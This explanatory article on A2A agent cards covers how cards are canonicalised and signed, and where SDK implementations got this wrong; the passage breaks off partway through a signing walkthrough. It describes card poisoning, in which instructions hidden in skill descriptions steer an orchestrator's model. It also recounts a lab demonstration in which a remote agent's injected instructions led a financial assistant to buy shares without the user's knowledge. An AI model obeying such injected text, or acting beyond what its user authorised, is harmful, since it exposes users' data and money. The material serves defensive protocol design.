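# Binding an AI agent's identity to its declared capabilities with signed agent cards, canonical schemas and attestation

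## Agent cards and why an orchestrator cannot take them at their word

An agent card is a JSON file (a plain-text format for structured data) in which an AI agent declares its identity, its skills, the network addresses where it takes requests, and how callers must authenticate. An AI agent here means a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, usually by calling other software. The publisher is the organisation that runs the agent and issues its card. The orchestrator is another agent, often belonging to a different company, that reads cards, chooses an agent and delegates a task to it.

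Agent cards in this sense come from Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents. Google released it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took it over that June. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. That August, the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation devoted to AI agents.

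According to *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), developers before A2A had to write new integration code for every pair of agents built on different frameworks. The original announcement, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), presented the card as the way an agent finds the best partner for a task. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) adds that this happens "without a human brokering the handoff". That is the attraction, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that something was wrong.

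### A route planner and its card

Suppose that a fictional company, Northway Maps, runs an agent that plans delivery routes. Its card, without most of the optional fields, looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Northway Route Planner",
  "description": "Plans driving routes for delivery vans.",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Northway Maps",
    "url": "https://northway.example"
  },
  "version": "1.0.0",
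  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agent.northway.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "plan-route",
      "name": "Plan a delivery route",
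      "description": "Finds the fastest order for up to 50 stops and avoids bridges too low for the van. Does not store addresses.",
      "tags": ["routing", "delivery"]
    }
  ]
}
```

Version 1.0 defines 14 top-level fields, eight of them required. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), a security study of A2A, identifies four that contain natural language for a model to read.

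| Field | Required | Contents | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | yes | Name of the agent | yes |
| `description` | yes | Purpose of the agent | yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | yes | Addresses, each with a transport and protocol version, in order of preference | no |
| `version` | yes | Version of the agent | no |
| `capabilities` | yes | Protocol features such as streaming | no |
| `defaultInputModes` | yes | Media types the agent accepts | no |
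| `defaultOutputModes` | yes | Media types the agent returns | no |
| `skills` | yes | For each skill an ID, name, description and tags, with optional example prompts | yes |
| `provider` | no | Publisher's name and website | yes |
| `documentationUrl` | no | Link to further documentation | no |
| `securitySchemes` | no | Ways in which a caller can authenticate | no |
| `securityRequirements` | no | Schemes a caller has to use | no |
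| `signatures` | no | Digital signatures over the card | no |
| `iconUrl` | no | Link to an icon | no |

Four is probably an undercount. The field definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* also allow a free-text description for every protocol extension inside `capabilities` and every login method inside `securitySchemes`. An orchestrator that pastes the whole file into its model includes these descriptions too.

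The name `capabilities` is misleading, because most of what a reader would call the agent's declared capabilities is in `skills`. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, calls `capabilities` a promise. Since Northway has set `pushNotifications` to false, its server has to answer any push-notification request with a particular error, and a caller can test that with a single request. It is much harder to hold a publisher to its skills, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "largely a descriptive concept", covering behaviours at which the agent "is likely to succeed". Ghumare likens the example prompts in a skill to product copy. An orchestrator reads `skills` when it decides which agent gets the work, so its choice rests mostly on the part of the card that software is least able to check.

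### From the card to a delegated task

Suppose a parcel company runs an orchestrator, and a dispatcher asks it to plan tomorrow's round for one van. The sequence below follows Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, with details from the specification and the project's guide, *Agent Discovery in A2A*.

1. The orchestrator needs at least one candidate. It may already know a domain such as agent.northway.example, it may search a registry (a catalogue of cards) by skill or tag, or its owner may have written an address into a configuration file.
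2. If it has a domain, it sends an ordinary web request for the file `/.well-known/agent-card.json` there, and the server returns the card. Public agents generally leave this file open to anyone, because a new client could hardly discover an agent whose card required a login. A registry may instead supply the card itself.
3. The orchestrator's software parses the card and copies the free text into the context window of its language model, meaning the text that the model processes when it produces its next output.
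4. The model compares the descriptions with the dispatcher's request and picks an agent.
5. The software goes down the list in `supportedInterfaces`, takes the first entry whose transport it supports, and sends the van's stops to that address. Northway's server typically opens a task with its own ID, reports progress, and returns the finished route.

Nobody at the parcel company ever looks at the card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues place the trust boundary where the card's text enters the model's context. Conventional code parses the card as data before that point. The model then reads the text alongside the dispatcher's request, and language models do not reliably separate text they should evaluate from text they should obey. An attacker can therefore poison the card by putting instructions to the model in a description, and so influence which agent it chooses before the advertised agent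 receives any requests. This attack is called card poisoning.

The parcel company could instead write code that filters on tags and never shows the skill descriptions to a model. But it would then lose most of their benefit, and it would still depend on the publisher's choice of tags.

Ghumare's sample client handles the whole exchange in three calls, which fetch the card, build a client from it and send the message. It has no separate step for checking who wrote the card. That is a reasonable simplification for an introductory guide that leaves security to its second part, but it shows how few steps a client needs to go from fetching a stranger's card to delegating a task.

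### Four questions about one card

Before customers' addresses leave the building, the parcel company would want to know:

- Who published this card?
- Has it changed?
- Are the statements in it true?
- Is the agent that answers the one in the card?

These are easy to run together, and a measure that settles one of them can leave the rest wide open.

The first thing an orchestrator cannot trust is a card's claim about who published it. An attacker can cheaply register northway-maps.example, copy Northway's card word for word, and change only the address in `supportedInterfaces`. If the copy turns up in a registry search, the orchestrator has two cards with the same name, the same skills and the same organisation under `provider`, a text field anyone can fill in. If it picks the wrong one, it sends a day's worth of names, addresses and door codes to the attacker. The security company Palo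 Alto Networks lists this kind of imitation, including the use of lookalike spellings, among the threats to A2A.

A card may also start out genuine and change later. Someone who breaks into Northway's web server can replace the address in the card with their own, pass each request on to the real agent, and return its routes. Because the vans would still run on time, the leak could go on for months. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider a compromised publisher more serious than a malicious newcomer, since the attacker takes over the trust the real publisher had earned, including a place on the parcel company's approved list. Northway itself could also make a harmful change. Palo Alto Networks uses the term "rug pull" for a trusted agent that turns malicious through an update to its card or its operating logic. Checking for changes therefore requires a baseline, because a card can be exactly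 what Northway issued this morning and still differ from what the parcel company reviewed last month.

Even a genuine, unaltered card may be false. Northway's card ends with a statement that the agent does not store addresses. If Northway stores and sells them, the parcel company has exposed its customers by trusting an authentic card. A dishonest publisher can write the same sentence as an honest one, so the orchestrator cannot tell them apart from the card alone.

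The card also doesn't show whether the software behind the address has changed. Northway may have tested an agent that avoids low bridges, then swapped in a cheaper model that doesn't. The card would remain byte-for-byte identical, and a van could get stuck under a bridge. By design, A2A makes such a swap hard to see from outside. As Ghumare explains, the caller gets a card, a task ID and the task's states, but cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory or model.

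Palo Alto Networks demonstrated what a dishonest remote agent can do once it has been given a task. A financial assistant asked a research assistant for market news. Before delivering the summary, the research assistant sent extra instructions that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's knowledge. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the summary. The demonstration took place in a laboratory, and the company had not observed the attack in the wild. The attack did not require a false statement in an agent card, so the identity of the software that answers should be considered separately from the card's claims.

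The same problems arise in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that A2A's move put both protocols in one foundation. An MCP server describes each of its tools, and a model reads the descriptions when it selects a tool. Palo Alto Networks finds close counterparts in MCP to poisoned cards, lookalike agents and rug pulls. It says, however, that MCP servers generally handle isolated calls, whereas an A2A agent can hold a long conversation and adapt its manipulation as it goes.

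### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Cryptography has standard tools for establishing where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same bytes always give the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the parcel company keeps the hash of the card it approved, it can tell next month whether it has received the same bytes. (The same bytes, not merely the same content: two programs may write the fields of one card in a different order, so both sides need an agreed canonical form.)

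A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. If the keys are long enough, working out the private key from the public one is computationally infeasible.

To sign a card digitally, Northway's software typically hashes it and runs a calculation on the hash with the private key. This produces a signature, a short string that can be sent with the card. Anyone with the card, the signature and the public key can then check whether the holder of the matching private key signed exactly those bytes, but the check doesn't show whether the card's claims are true.

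The verifier still needs to know whose public key it has, since an attacker can also generate a key pair and label it "Northway". A certificate is a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, signed by an organisation that the verifier already trusts, usually a certificate authority. Browsers check one whenever they open a secure web page. The A2A specification requires encrypted connections in production and recommends that clients check the server's certificate in the same way.

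A certificate of this kind protects the connection, not the card. The orchestrator can use it to confirm that it has reached a server entitled to use the name agent.northway.example, but not that the server belongs to the company the dispatcher had in mind. If the orchestrator downloads Northway's card from a registry, it checks the registry's certificate, not Northway's. A2A also supports a signature inside the card, which stays with the card when it is copied.

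### Protocol-level defence

The parcel company can protect itself in its own software, for example by keeping a list of approved agents or asking the dispatcher to confirm before any address goes out. Palo Alto Networks recommends human approval for sensitive actions, through a channel that the language model cannot influence. Every company that runs an orchestrator has to build these application-level defences for itself.

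A protocol-level defence, such as the encrypted connection, is a check built into the shared protocol. The protocol fixes the form of the evidence and the steps for verifying it, so a publisher and an orchestrator with no previous dealings can each carry out their part. But a protocol can only standardise checks that make sense for every application, so it cannot include checks that depend on van heights or on what the parcel company has promised its customers.

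How much such a defence achieves also depends on the specification's wording. Technical specifications give "MUST", "SHOULD" and "MAY" fixed meanings, and in A2A publishers MAY sign their cards while clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. A publisher can therefore leave its card unsigned, and an orchestrator with a reason to skip the check can do so, without breaking the rules. The specification also provides no test of whether a card's text is true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues go further and write that it has no normative guidance on judging whether a card is trustworthy, beyond whether it fits the schema, which is slightly too strong given the recommendation to verify signatures.

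## How a card gets one canonical form that every verifier can reproduce

To check a signature on Northway's card, the parcel company's software has to hash exactly the same bytes that Northway's software hashed. But most programs parse JSON into an object and discard the original text, and when they write the object out again, the text may be different.

Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* gives an example of two texts that Python parses into equal objects but that have different hashes. With two flags from Northway's card, it could look like this:

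```json
{"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false}
{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":true}
```

An A2A client would read the same settings from either line, but their SHA-256 hashes are unrelated because the second line orders its keys differently and has no spaces. Programs also differ in whether they write a number as `1` or `1.0`, and whether they write an accented letter directly or as an escape code such as `\u00e9`.

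A card's canonical form is the single byte string that every correct implementation derives from it. A2A first selects which fields to include, then writes them according to the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). JCS has a published specification and ready-made libraries. Most of the problems so far have come from field selection, which is specific to A2A.

### Which fields go into the string

The authoritative definition of A2A's data is a file in Protocol Buffers, Google's language for describing data structures. Software built from such a file can fill in fields the publisher left out with default values (the empty string, `false`, zero or the empty list). After loading a card, a verifier may therefore be unable to tell whether Northway wrote `"streaming": false` or omitted the field.

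The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deals with this by sorting fields according to their labels in the Protocol Buffers file:

- A field with the label REQUIRED always stays, even if it is empty.
- A field with the keyword `optional` stays if the publisher set it, even to its default value. If the publisher did not set it, it goes.
- Any other field goes if it holds its default value. Lists that are not REQUIRED belong here, because Protocol Buffers has no way to distinguish an empty list from a missing one.
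- The `signatures` field always goes, since a signature cannot cover itself.

The specification works through a fragment of a card:

```json
{
  "name": "Example Agent",
  "description": "",
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": false,
    "pushNotifications": false,
    "extensions": []
  },
  "skills": []
}
```

| Field | Value | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | `"Example Agent"` | REQUIRED | stays |
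| `description` | empty string | REQUIRED | stays |
| `capabilities` | object | REQUIRED | stays, after the same treatment of its contents |
| `streaming` | `false` | `optional`, set | stays |
| `pushNotifications` | `false` | `optional`, set | stays |
| `extensions` | empty list | neither | goes |
| `skills` | empty list | REQUIRED | stays |

JCS then sorts the keys and removes the whitespace, which gives the final string:

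```json
{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Example Agent","skills":[]}
```

This fragment could not come from a valid card, because the specification elsewhere requires every REQUIRED list to contain at least one element. A validator should reject the empty `skills` list before anyone signs the card.

### A shorter instruction that gives a different string

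The specification's numbered steps for creating and checking a signature do not repeat these rules. They tell the developer to "remove properties with default values", exclude `signatures` and apply JCS. This is probably shorthand for the full rules, but someone who works from the steps alone will delete the empty description, both `false` flags and both empty lists. The result is much shorter:

```json
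{"capabilities":{},"name":"Example Agent"}
```

A programmer who also counts an empty object as a default value would end up with `{"name":"Example Agent"}`. If the publisher signs the long string and the verifier computes either of the short ones, the check fails even though nobody has changed the card. The check passes if both compute the same short string, so a developer who tests signing code only against their own verification code would never notice the mistake.

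The problem also affects ordinary cards. Northway's card sets `pushNotifications` to `false`. That field stays under the full rules but is deleted under the literal reading, so two careful developers could produce different canonical forms of the card.

Under the literal reading, the signature also protects less of the card. A card that sets push notifications to `false` has the same canonical form as one that omits the setting, so an intermediary could change one into the other without invalidating the signature. This hardly matters for push notifications, because omitting the setting has the same practical effect as `false`.

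### What JCS settles and what it leaves alone

Rundgren (2020) published *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* as RFC 8785 in June 2020. JCS uses JavaScript's rules for writing numbers and strings, sorts the keys of every object by their character codes, and omits whitespace between elements. The RFC is an informational document from an independent author, not an Internet standard, but A2A requires JCS for signed cards.

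Canonicalization keeps lists in their original order. This suits `supportedInterfaces`, where the first entry is the preferred one, but swapping two skills also changes the card's hash, even if their order doesn't matter.

An implementer can check the details against Trusted Shops' *Test Vectors*, which gives sample inputs from another protocol that uses JCS, each with the exact output and its hash. One sample contains the German word "Straße", which JCS leaves as it is. Python's standard JSON writer turns it into `Stra\u00dfe` unless the programmer changes a setting, so a signer who only sorts keys and strips spaces will produce the wrong output for any card that contains a character like "ß". The same sample contains a null value, an empty list and an empty object. JCS keeps all of them, so a JCS library cannot carry out A2A's first stage, which needs separate code.

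*RFC 8785* requires every JSON number to fit JavaScript's 64-bit floating-point format, which rounds 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992. It therefore recommends writing integers that need more precision as strings. Agent cards mostly avoid this problem because A2A's card fields hold text, true-or-false values, lists and objects. Numbers can appear only in the free-form `params` of a protocol extension.

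JCS also doesn't convert different Unicode representations of the same character to a single form. An "é" can be a single character, or an "e" followed by a combining accent. Unicode normalisation converts one into the other, but RFC 8785 leaves it out and requires all software to preserve strings "as is". A registry that normalises its text will break the signature on any card whose accents it changes, even though the card looks the same on screen.

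The same rule lets through a more dangerous look-alike, such as "Northway" written with a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin one. An attacker can sign the canonical form of a card bearing that name with their own key, and the signature will be mathematically valid. Canonicalisation guarantees that the two names produce different bytes, but a person or a language model may see no difference between them.

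### Checks that fail on honest cards

Version 0.3 of A2A had a field for signatures, but version 1.0 was the first to specify how to produce and check them. The Agentic AI Foundation says the official software development kits (SDKs) supply the building blocks, so developers are "wiring, not implementing", but the early history of those building blocks gives some reason for doubt.

In December 2025, *feat* (sokoliva, 2025) added the Python SDK's first code for canonicalising and signing cards. Before hashing a card, the code called a helper function to delete empty values, but the helper used Python's truth test, which also counts `false` and `0` as empty. A card that explicitly set streaming to `false` therefore lost that field without warning, as cchinchilla-dev (2026) pointed out in *fix(core): preserve legitimate falsy values in _clean_empty*. The fix came out in version 0.3.24 on 20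 February 2026, ten weeks after the original code.

It did not bring the helper fully into line with the specification. The corrected version still deletes empty strings, lists and objects, whether or not the field is REQUIRED. On the specification's fragment it would give yet another string:

```json
{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":false},"name":"Example Agent"}
```

This matters mainly for `capabilities`, since most REQUIRED fields in a sensible card are not empty. An agent with no optional features can properly publish `"capabilities": {}`, which the full rules keep but the helper deletes.

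The same case caused a failure in CapiscIO's verification software, which is written in Go. CapiscIO's *crypto* (2025) documents a function that removes `signatures` and sorts the keys. The function first loaded the card into a fixed Go structure, so its output included an empty `protocolVersion` and an empty `capabilities` even when the card lacked those fields. As a result, cards signed with the Python SDK failed verification. A bug report proposed leaving out both fields when they are empty. That would be right for `protocolVersion`, which is not a top-level field in version 1.0. But `capabilities` is REQUIRED, so leaving it out when the card contains an empty one would repeat the Python SDK's mistake, even though the two implementations would then agree.

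JCS requires more than sorted keys. For example, it leaves `&` unchanged, while Go's standard encoder writes it as `\u0026` by default. A card from a publisher called "Maps & Routes" could fail verification for that reason alone.

Deleting too much can break the check, and it can also let an altered card pass. In version 0.3, a card that requires callers to present an API key lists the key with an empty list of permissions, as in `"security": [{"api-key": []}]`. By the logic that cchinchilla-dev describes, the helper would delete the empty list, then the object around it, and finally the whole field. Someone could then remove the authentication requirement from a signed card, and the Python check would still pass. The damage would be small, because the agent's server would still refuse callers without a key. However, AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of an open-source agent framework,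 says a signature should catch a dropped authentication requirement.

A card can also change shape when software parses it. Version 0.3 defined its data in both Protocol Buffers and JSON Schema (a language for describing the permitted contents of a JSON file), and the two definitions had drifted apart. One wrote a login method as `{"type": "openIdConnect"}`, while the other used the method's name as a key, such as `oauth2SecurityScheme`. The JavaScript SDK, a2a-js, could not read cards in the Protocol Buffers style until March 2026, when *fix* (ishymko, 2026) made it convert them to the other style. This parsing failure would have affected unsigned cards too, but the conversion matters to anyone who adds signature checks later. A client must canonicalise the card before converting it, because otherwise it will hash text that the publisher never signed.

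Publishers can cause a mismatch by changing a card after signing it. When AG2's server starts, it sets two flags in `capabilities` based on whether the operator has configured push notifications and an extended card (a fuller version for logged-in callers). If this changes a flag in a card that is already signed, the signature no longer matches the card. AG2 then reports a stale signature and does not start. This is much better than serving the card, because each client would discover the problem separately and be unable to fix it.

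Those clients would learn little from the error, because AG2 notes that an altered card, a wrong key and a forbidden algorithm all produce the same message, "No valid signature found". A disagreement over default values would presumably produce it too. AG2 advises operators to treat any failure as a hard stop. This is the right policy against forgery, but operators who have traced several failures to library bugs may be slower to investigate the next one.

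#### Fields that the verifier does not recognise

Under the specification, software ignores unrecognised fields so that old clients can read newer cards, but there is no rule for handling those fields during canonicalisation. Suppose Northway adds a field called `fleetSize` and signs the card with it. A verifier that works on the raw JSON keeps the field and gets the right hash. If the verifier's library instead loads the card into a fixed structure, the field is lost, the hash comes out wrong and verification fails.

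The specification's own signed sample card has this problem. It uses a top-level field called `security`, but the version 1.0 field table lists `securityRequirements` instead. A strict parser would drop the sample's login requirement, so its canonical form would differ from that of a signer who had kept it.

Bernstein, a server for agents, signs cards with a list of its web addresses and a separate authentication section, neither of which is in the A2A definition. Its cards should verify in software that preserves the raw JSON but fail verification in software built strictly on A2A's types.

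Producing one canonical form is harder during the transition between versions. To keep old clients working, ishymko, in *[Feat]: 0.3 compatibility*, planned for servers on the 1.0 Python SDK to publish the fields of both versions in one card. If the server signs the 1.0 fields and then adds the old ones, a 1.0 client that discards the old fields will verify the card, but a client that hashes every field will reject it. The signature would also not cover the old fields, including a top-level `url`. An attacker could alter that URL without that 1.0 client detecting the change, and a 0.3 client that does not check signatures would send its tasks to the altered address.

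### Signing the exact bytes instead

In all of these failures, the verifier rebuilds the signed text from a parsed card. Critics of canonicalisation would rather the publisher sign the bytes it sends and the verifier check those bytes before parsing anything.

*How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019), by the security consultancy Latacora, describes a method in which the sender turns the object into text in any way it likes, computes an authentication code over that text, and attaches the code to the message. The verifier doesn't have to rebuild the text, so neither side has to care about key order or default values. The article discusses codes made with a shared secret, but the argument applies equally to public-key signatures.

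*DSSE* turns the idea into a general format, and gives a smaller attack surface as its reason for avoiding canonicalisation. The name is short for *Dead Simple Signing Envelope*, and the envelope has three fields:

```json
{
  "payload": "<the card's bytes, in Base64>",
  "payloadType": "<what kind of file this is>",
  "signatures": [{ "keyid": "<which key>", "sig": "<signature>" }]
}
```

The payload is encoded in Base64, which represents arbitrary bytes as plain characters. A verifier decodes the payload, checks the signature and only then parses the card. The signature covers the type, the payload and the length of each, so nobody can move the boundary between type and payload undetected. Covering the type also prevents an attacker from reusing a signature from one kind of document with another. A2A's signatures carry only the generic type "JOSE", which does not identify the signed object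 as an agent card.

At least one established project, in-toto, has stopped canonicalising its records before signing them. It is a framework for recording how people and tools built a piece of software. Krishna, whose Google Summer of Code project *in-toto* was to replace the old format with DSSE, justifies the change by saying that canonicalisation "should be avoided for security reasons".

XML, an older data format whose signature standard depends on canonicalisation, is the usual cautionary example. SSOReady, a company that builds login software, compares this approach unfavourably with signing a message's bytes directly. DI Management's *Canonicalization of an XML document*, a guide to doing the procedure by hand, describes "really complicated arcane rules" and advises readers to avoid the features that trigger them.

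This complexity contributed to a flaw, disclosed in 2018, in several products that use signed XML to log people in. XML allows comments, and the usual canonical form omits them, so adding a comment does not invalidate a signature. An attacker could register the name `admin@corp.example.evil.example`, obtain a signed login for it, and insert a comment after `corp.example`. Some libraries read only the part of the name before the comment and logged the attacker in as the administrator.

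This example applies to A2A because its canonical form also omits some fields. Anyone can add `"extensions": []` to a signed card without changing its canonical form. This is harmless as long as every program treats an empty list and a missing one alike, but an attacker would look for a program that doesn't. An attacker could also use a JSON file that contains the same key twice. JCS forbids duplicate keys, but many parsers accept them, some keeping the first value and others the last. If the signature check uses one parser and the rest of the client uses another, the client may verify one address and contact a different one.

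The comparison with XML is limited because JSON has no comments or namespaces, and an A2A signature covers the whole card except one top-level field, whereas an XML signature may cover a fragment in the middle of a document. JCS itself is small enough to test thoroughly.

Blockchain Commons, which promotes a binary format with only one valid encoding for any content, objects to JSON-LD, a form of JSON for linked data, because software has to interpret a document's meaning before it can produce the bytes to sign. This objection seems more relevant because A2A has a milder version of the same problem. A verifier needs the label of every field before it can canonicalise a card, so the canonical form depends on which edition of the schema its library was built from.

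#### Why A2A canonicalises anyway

The documentation of Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a Rust library, describes how a verifier can parse a card with its own JSON library, write it out again, apply JCS, and get the same bytes as the signer. Without JCS, according to the documentation, differences in key order between Rust and Python would have broken every check between them.

That is true of key order. But the library has no separate step for default values, and its card still contains top-level fields from version 0.3. Its tests use the same Rust code to sign a card, write it to JSON, read it back and verify it, so they cannot reveal incompatibilities with other implementations.

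A better argument for canonicalisation is that it keeps the card readable. As Rundgren explains, the data travels in its original form while the cryptography works on a canonical copy. A client that does not check signatures can read a signed A2A card like an unsigned one, and a registry can index its skills. A DSSE envelope would encode the card as Base64, making it about a third longer, and every existing client would need new code to open it. The publisher could instead put the signature in a separate file, but a client might then download the new card with the old signature during an update.

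Latacora advises against putting a signature inside the object it signs "if you can help it", but recognises a niche use for this when several intermediate systems need to read the object and none may change it. An agent card that passes through registries and caches on its way to an orchestrator closely fits that description.

The strongest reason to sign a canonical form instead of the served bytes is specific to A2A. The protocol also runs over gRPC, a remote-call system that sends Protocol Buffers in binary. An extended card sent this way was never JSON text, so there are no served JSON bytes to sign. Signing the binary encoding would not work either, because it differs from the JSON that other clients receive. A2A could include the signed JSON text in the gRPC message, but the message would then contain the card twice, and the two copies might differ.

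For a card that only sits at a web address, signing the bytes looks simpler and safer. A2A cards also pass through gRPC and registries, so canonicalising them is a reasonable choice, though the handling of default values is a weak point. A shared set of test cards with expected strings and hashes, like the one Trusted Shops publishes, would have exposed the Python and CapiscIO errors quickly. The specification's signing section has only one partial worked example and no hash.

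A label identifying the canonicalization rules in use would also help. IETF's *x402-canonicalisation-jcs* (2026), a draft for payments between agents, puts a `canon_version` field inside the data so that a verifier can tell which version of the rules applies. It also narrows the schema before JCS runs, for instance by requiring timestamps to be integers rather than text. An A2A verifier has no such label, so if a check fails, it cannot tell whether the signer followed the full rules or the shortcut.

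Client developers can remove part of the risk without waiting for a new specification. After verifying a card, the client should pass on only the parsed object that it canonicalised and never reread the downloaded text. The duplicate-key attack then fails because only one parser has read that text.

Other proposals do not use A2A's format. A February 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops Internet standards, would encode agent cards as SD-JWTs, signed tokens that let an agent reveal some of its skills to one caller and withhold them from another. The issuer signs hashes of the hidden parts exactly as it encoded them, so this design needs no canonical form either.

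### Closed field lists and fixed skill vocabularies

A strict schema would remove much of the difficulty with unrecognised fields, because it lists the allowed fields, gives each one a type, and rejects everything else. The signer and verifier would then work from the same set of fields, at least while they use the same schema version. A misspelled `securityRequirments` would cause an error instead of silently leaving an agent without its login rules.

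The 1.0 Python SDK partly does this. According to ABI-Core's *Migrating to a2a-sdk 1.0*, a guide for users of an agent platform, the old card object accepted any field, while the new one accepts only those in the protocol. The platform had to move its own fields out of the card object, including a task list, the language model's settings and the credentials its agents use to authenticate. Credentials don't belong in a file that anyone can download, and a closed list of fields at least forces developers to decide where else to put them.

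Some developers work around the restriction. SciTeX's *ADR-0004* (2026), a design record for a system that runs agents in containers, keeps extra data under a key beginning with `x-` and strips it before checking the card against the schema. The extra data includes a setting that marks an upstream agent as trusted or untrusted. If the signature covers only the fields that remain after stripping, anyone who can edit the card can change "untrusted" to "trusted" without invalidating the signature.

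A schema can also omit fields needed to verify a signature. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* is a trimmed version of the A2A card with five fields: name, description, interfaces, version and skills. It has no signature field and drops the REQUIRED `capabilities` field, so someone who receives only this version can't reconstruct the text that the publisher signed. A service that trims cards has to verify them first, and anyone who receives the trimmed cards has to trust that it did.

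Rejecting unknown fields also breaks compatibility between versions. A strict 1.0 verifier would refuse a card that keeps the old 0.3 fields for compatibility, and clients that had not yet updated would refuse cards containing any field added in a future version. The specification therefore recommends ignoring unknown fields. Its sanctioned way to add data is through extensions, each with its own URI and a free-form `params` object. But `params` can hold arbitrary data, so a schema that allows extensions still accepts undefined fields there, even if it rejects them everywhere else.

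None of this prevents card poisoning, since a schema that requires text will accept any text. A typed vocabulary replaces the free text with entries from a shared catalogue. AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, does this in its Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF), where an agent's record lists its skills using categories from a common hierarchy. Code can compare these entries without a language model, and a publisher cannot hide instructions for a language model in a category code.

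A catalogue might well have an entry for Northway's route planning, but it is unlikely to have one for avoiding bridges that are too low for a particular van, which may be the reason the parcel company would choose this agent. The catalogue's maintainers could add a typed field for vehicle height, but then someone would need one for vehicle weight. A publisher with a new skill would have to wait for a revision or file it under the nearest category. An orchestrator would see a hundred agents with the code for route planning and have little basis for choosing among them.

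One compromise is to have code shortlist agents by their catalogue entries and keep the descriptions for the people who approve them. This suits a company with a few dozen approved suppliers better than an orchestrator meant to find suitable new agents on its own. The compromise also makes the catalogue part of what the publisher signs. If the maintainers later widen the category "route planning" to include storing past routes, Northway's card keeps the same bytes and a valid signature, but its meaning changes unless the card records which catalogue version it used.

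## The view that publishers should sign their own cards

Once Northway and the parcel company can derive the same bytes from a card, someone has to sign them. In A2A, that is the publisher, so Northway signs with its own key and the parcel company decides whether to accept that key.

### Existing standards and local trust decisions

A2A's designers wanted to reuse what the web already had. The protocol treats an agent like any other business application and leaves encryption, login and server identity to the methods that websites use. In a talk abstract published by AGNTCon + MCPCon (2026), two maintainers describe a "deliberate choice to prioritise maturity over reinvention" in version 1.0. Card signatures also reuse an existing format, IETF's *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, which dates from 2015 and has libraries in most programming languages. A developer who has written code to check login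 tokens has probably used it already.

Because signing is optional, publishers and clients can adopt it at different times. An operator using AG2's framework can sign its own card without checking others, or check others without signing its own. If an agent serves only one company's internal network, signing its card may not be worth the work of managing a key. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the reference page for a tool that checks published cards, advises operators to repair or remove a malformed signature because "unsigned cards are fine".

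The designers also let each operator decide whose signatures count. Lin (2026), writing for a company that sells gateways for agent traffic, argues in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that a standard can specify the cryptographic format but that establishing trust is an operational decision. Each operator needs a trust policy covering which issuers it accepts, where it gets their keys, which algorithms it allows, and what it does when someone revokes a key or card. A hospital and a hobbyist would want different policies, and if the protocol imposed a single list of accepted publishers, someone would have to maintain it. This division is sensible, though it leaves the hardest part of the problem, deciding whom to trust, outside the protocol.

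### From version 0.3 to working code

Surapaneni and Stephens (2025) introduced version 0.3 on 31 July 2025 in *Announcing a complete developer toolkit for scaling A2A agents on Google Cloud*, which mentioned "the ability to sign security cards" in half a line. The Python SDK's signing code followed in December, and the exact procedure came with version 1.0 in March 2026. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists signed cards among the project's key achievements. The JavaScript SDK, which has its own functions for canonicalising and verifying cards, reached its stable 1.0 release on 22 July 2026, according to Ghumare.

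The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives these requirements different force:

| What the publisher or client does | Force |
|---|---|
| Publisher signs the card | MAY |
| Publisher canonicalises the card before signing | MUST |
| Signature header names the algorithm (`alg`) and the key (`kid`) | MUST |
| Signature header gives a web address for the public key (`jku`) | MAY |
| Client verifies at least one signature before trusting a card | SHOULD |
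| Client fetches public keys over a secure channel | SHOULD |
| Client keeps its own store of trusted keys | MAY |
| Client refuses expired or revoked keys | MUST |

Read strictly, the recommendation to verify means that a client should not trust an unsigned card, since there is nothing to verify. Lin takes it to mean only that clients should verify signatures when a card has them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, gives the same interpretation and adds that an unsigned card can conform to the specification and still fail the recipient's policy. Under this second reading, an attacker could avoid verification by deleting the signature, unless the client's policy rejects unsigned cards.

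The table's firmest rule for clients is one of the hardest to follow, because the specification doesn't explain how a client would learn that a key has expired or that its owner has revoked it.

### Signing Northway's card

Northway first writes a small JSON object, the protected header:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "northway-2026",
  "jku": "https://agent.northway.example/keys.json"
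}
```

`alg` names the signature algorithm. ES256 combines SHA-256 with a widely used elliptic curve called P-256. `typ` is a generic label for the format. `kid` is a name that Northway has chosen for its key, and the optional `jku` is the address of a key set, a JSON file with one or more public keys. Northway's software then does the following:

1. It removes the `signatures` field, if the card has one, and produces the canonical form of the rest.
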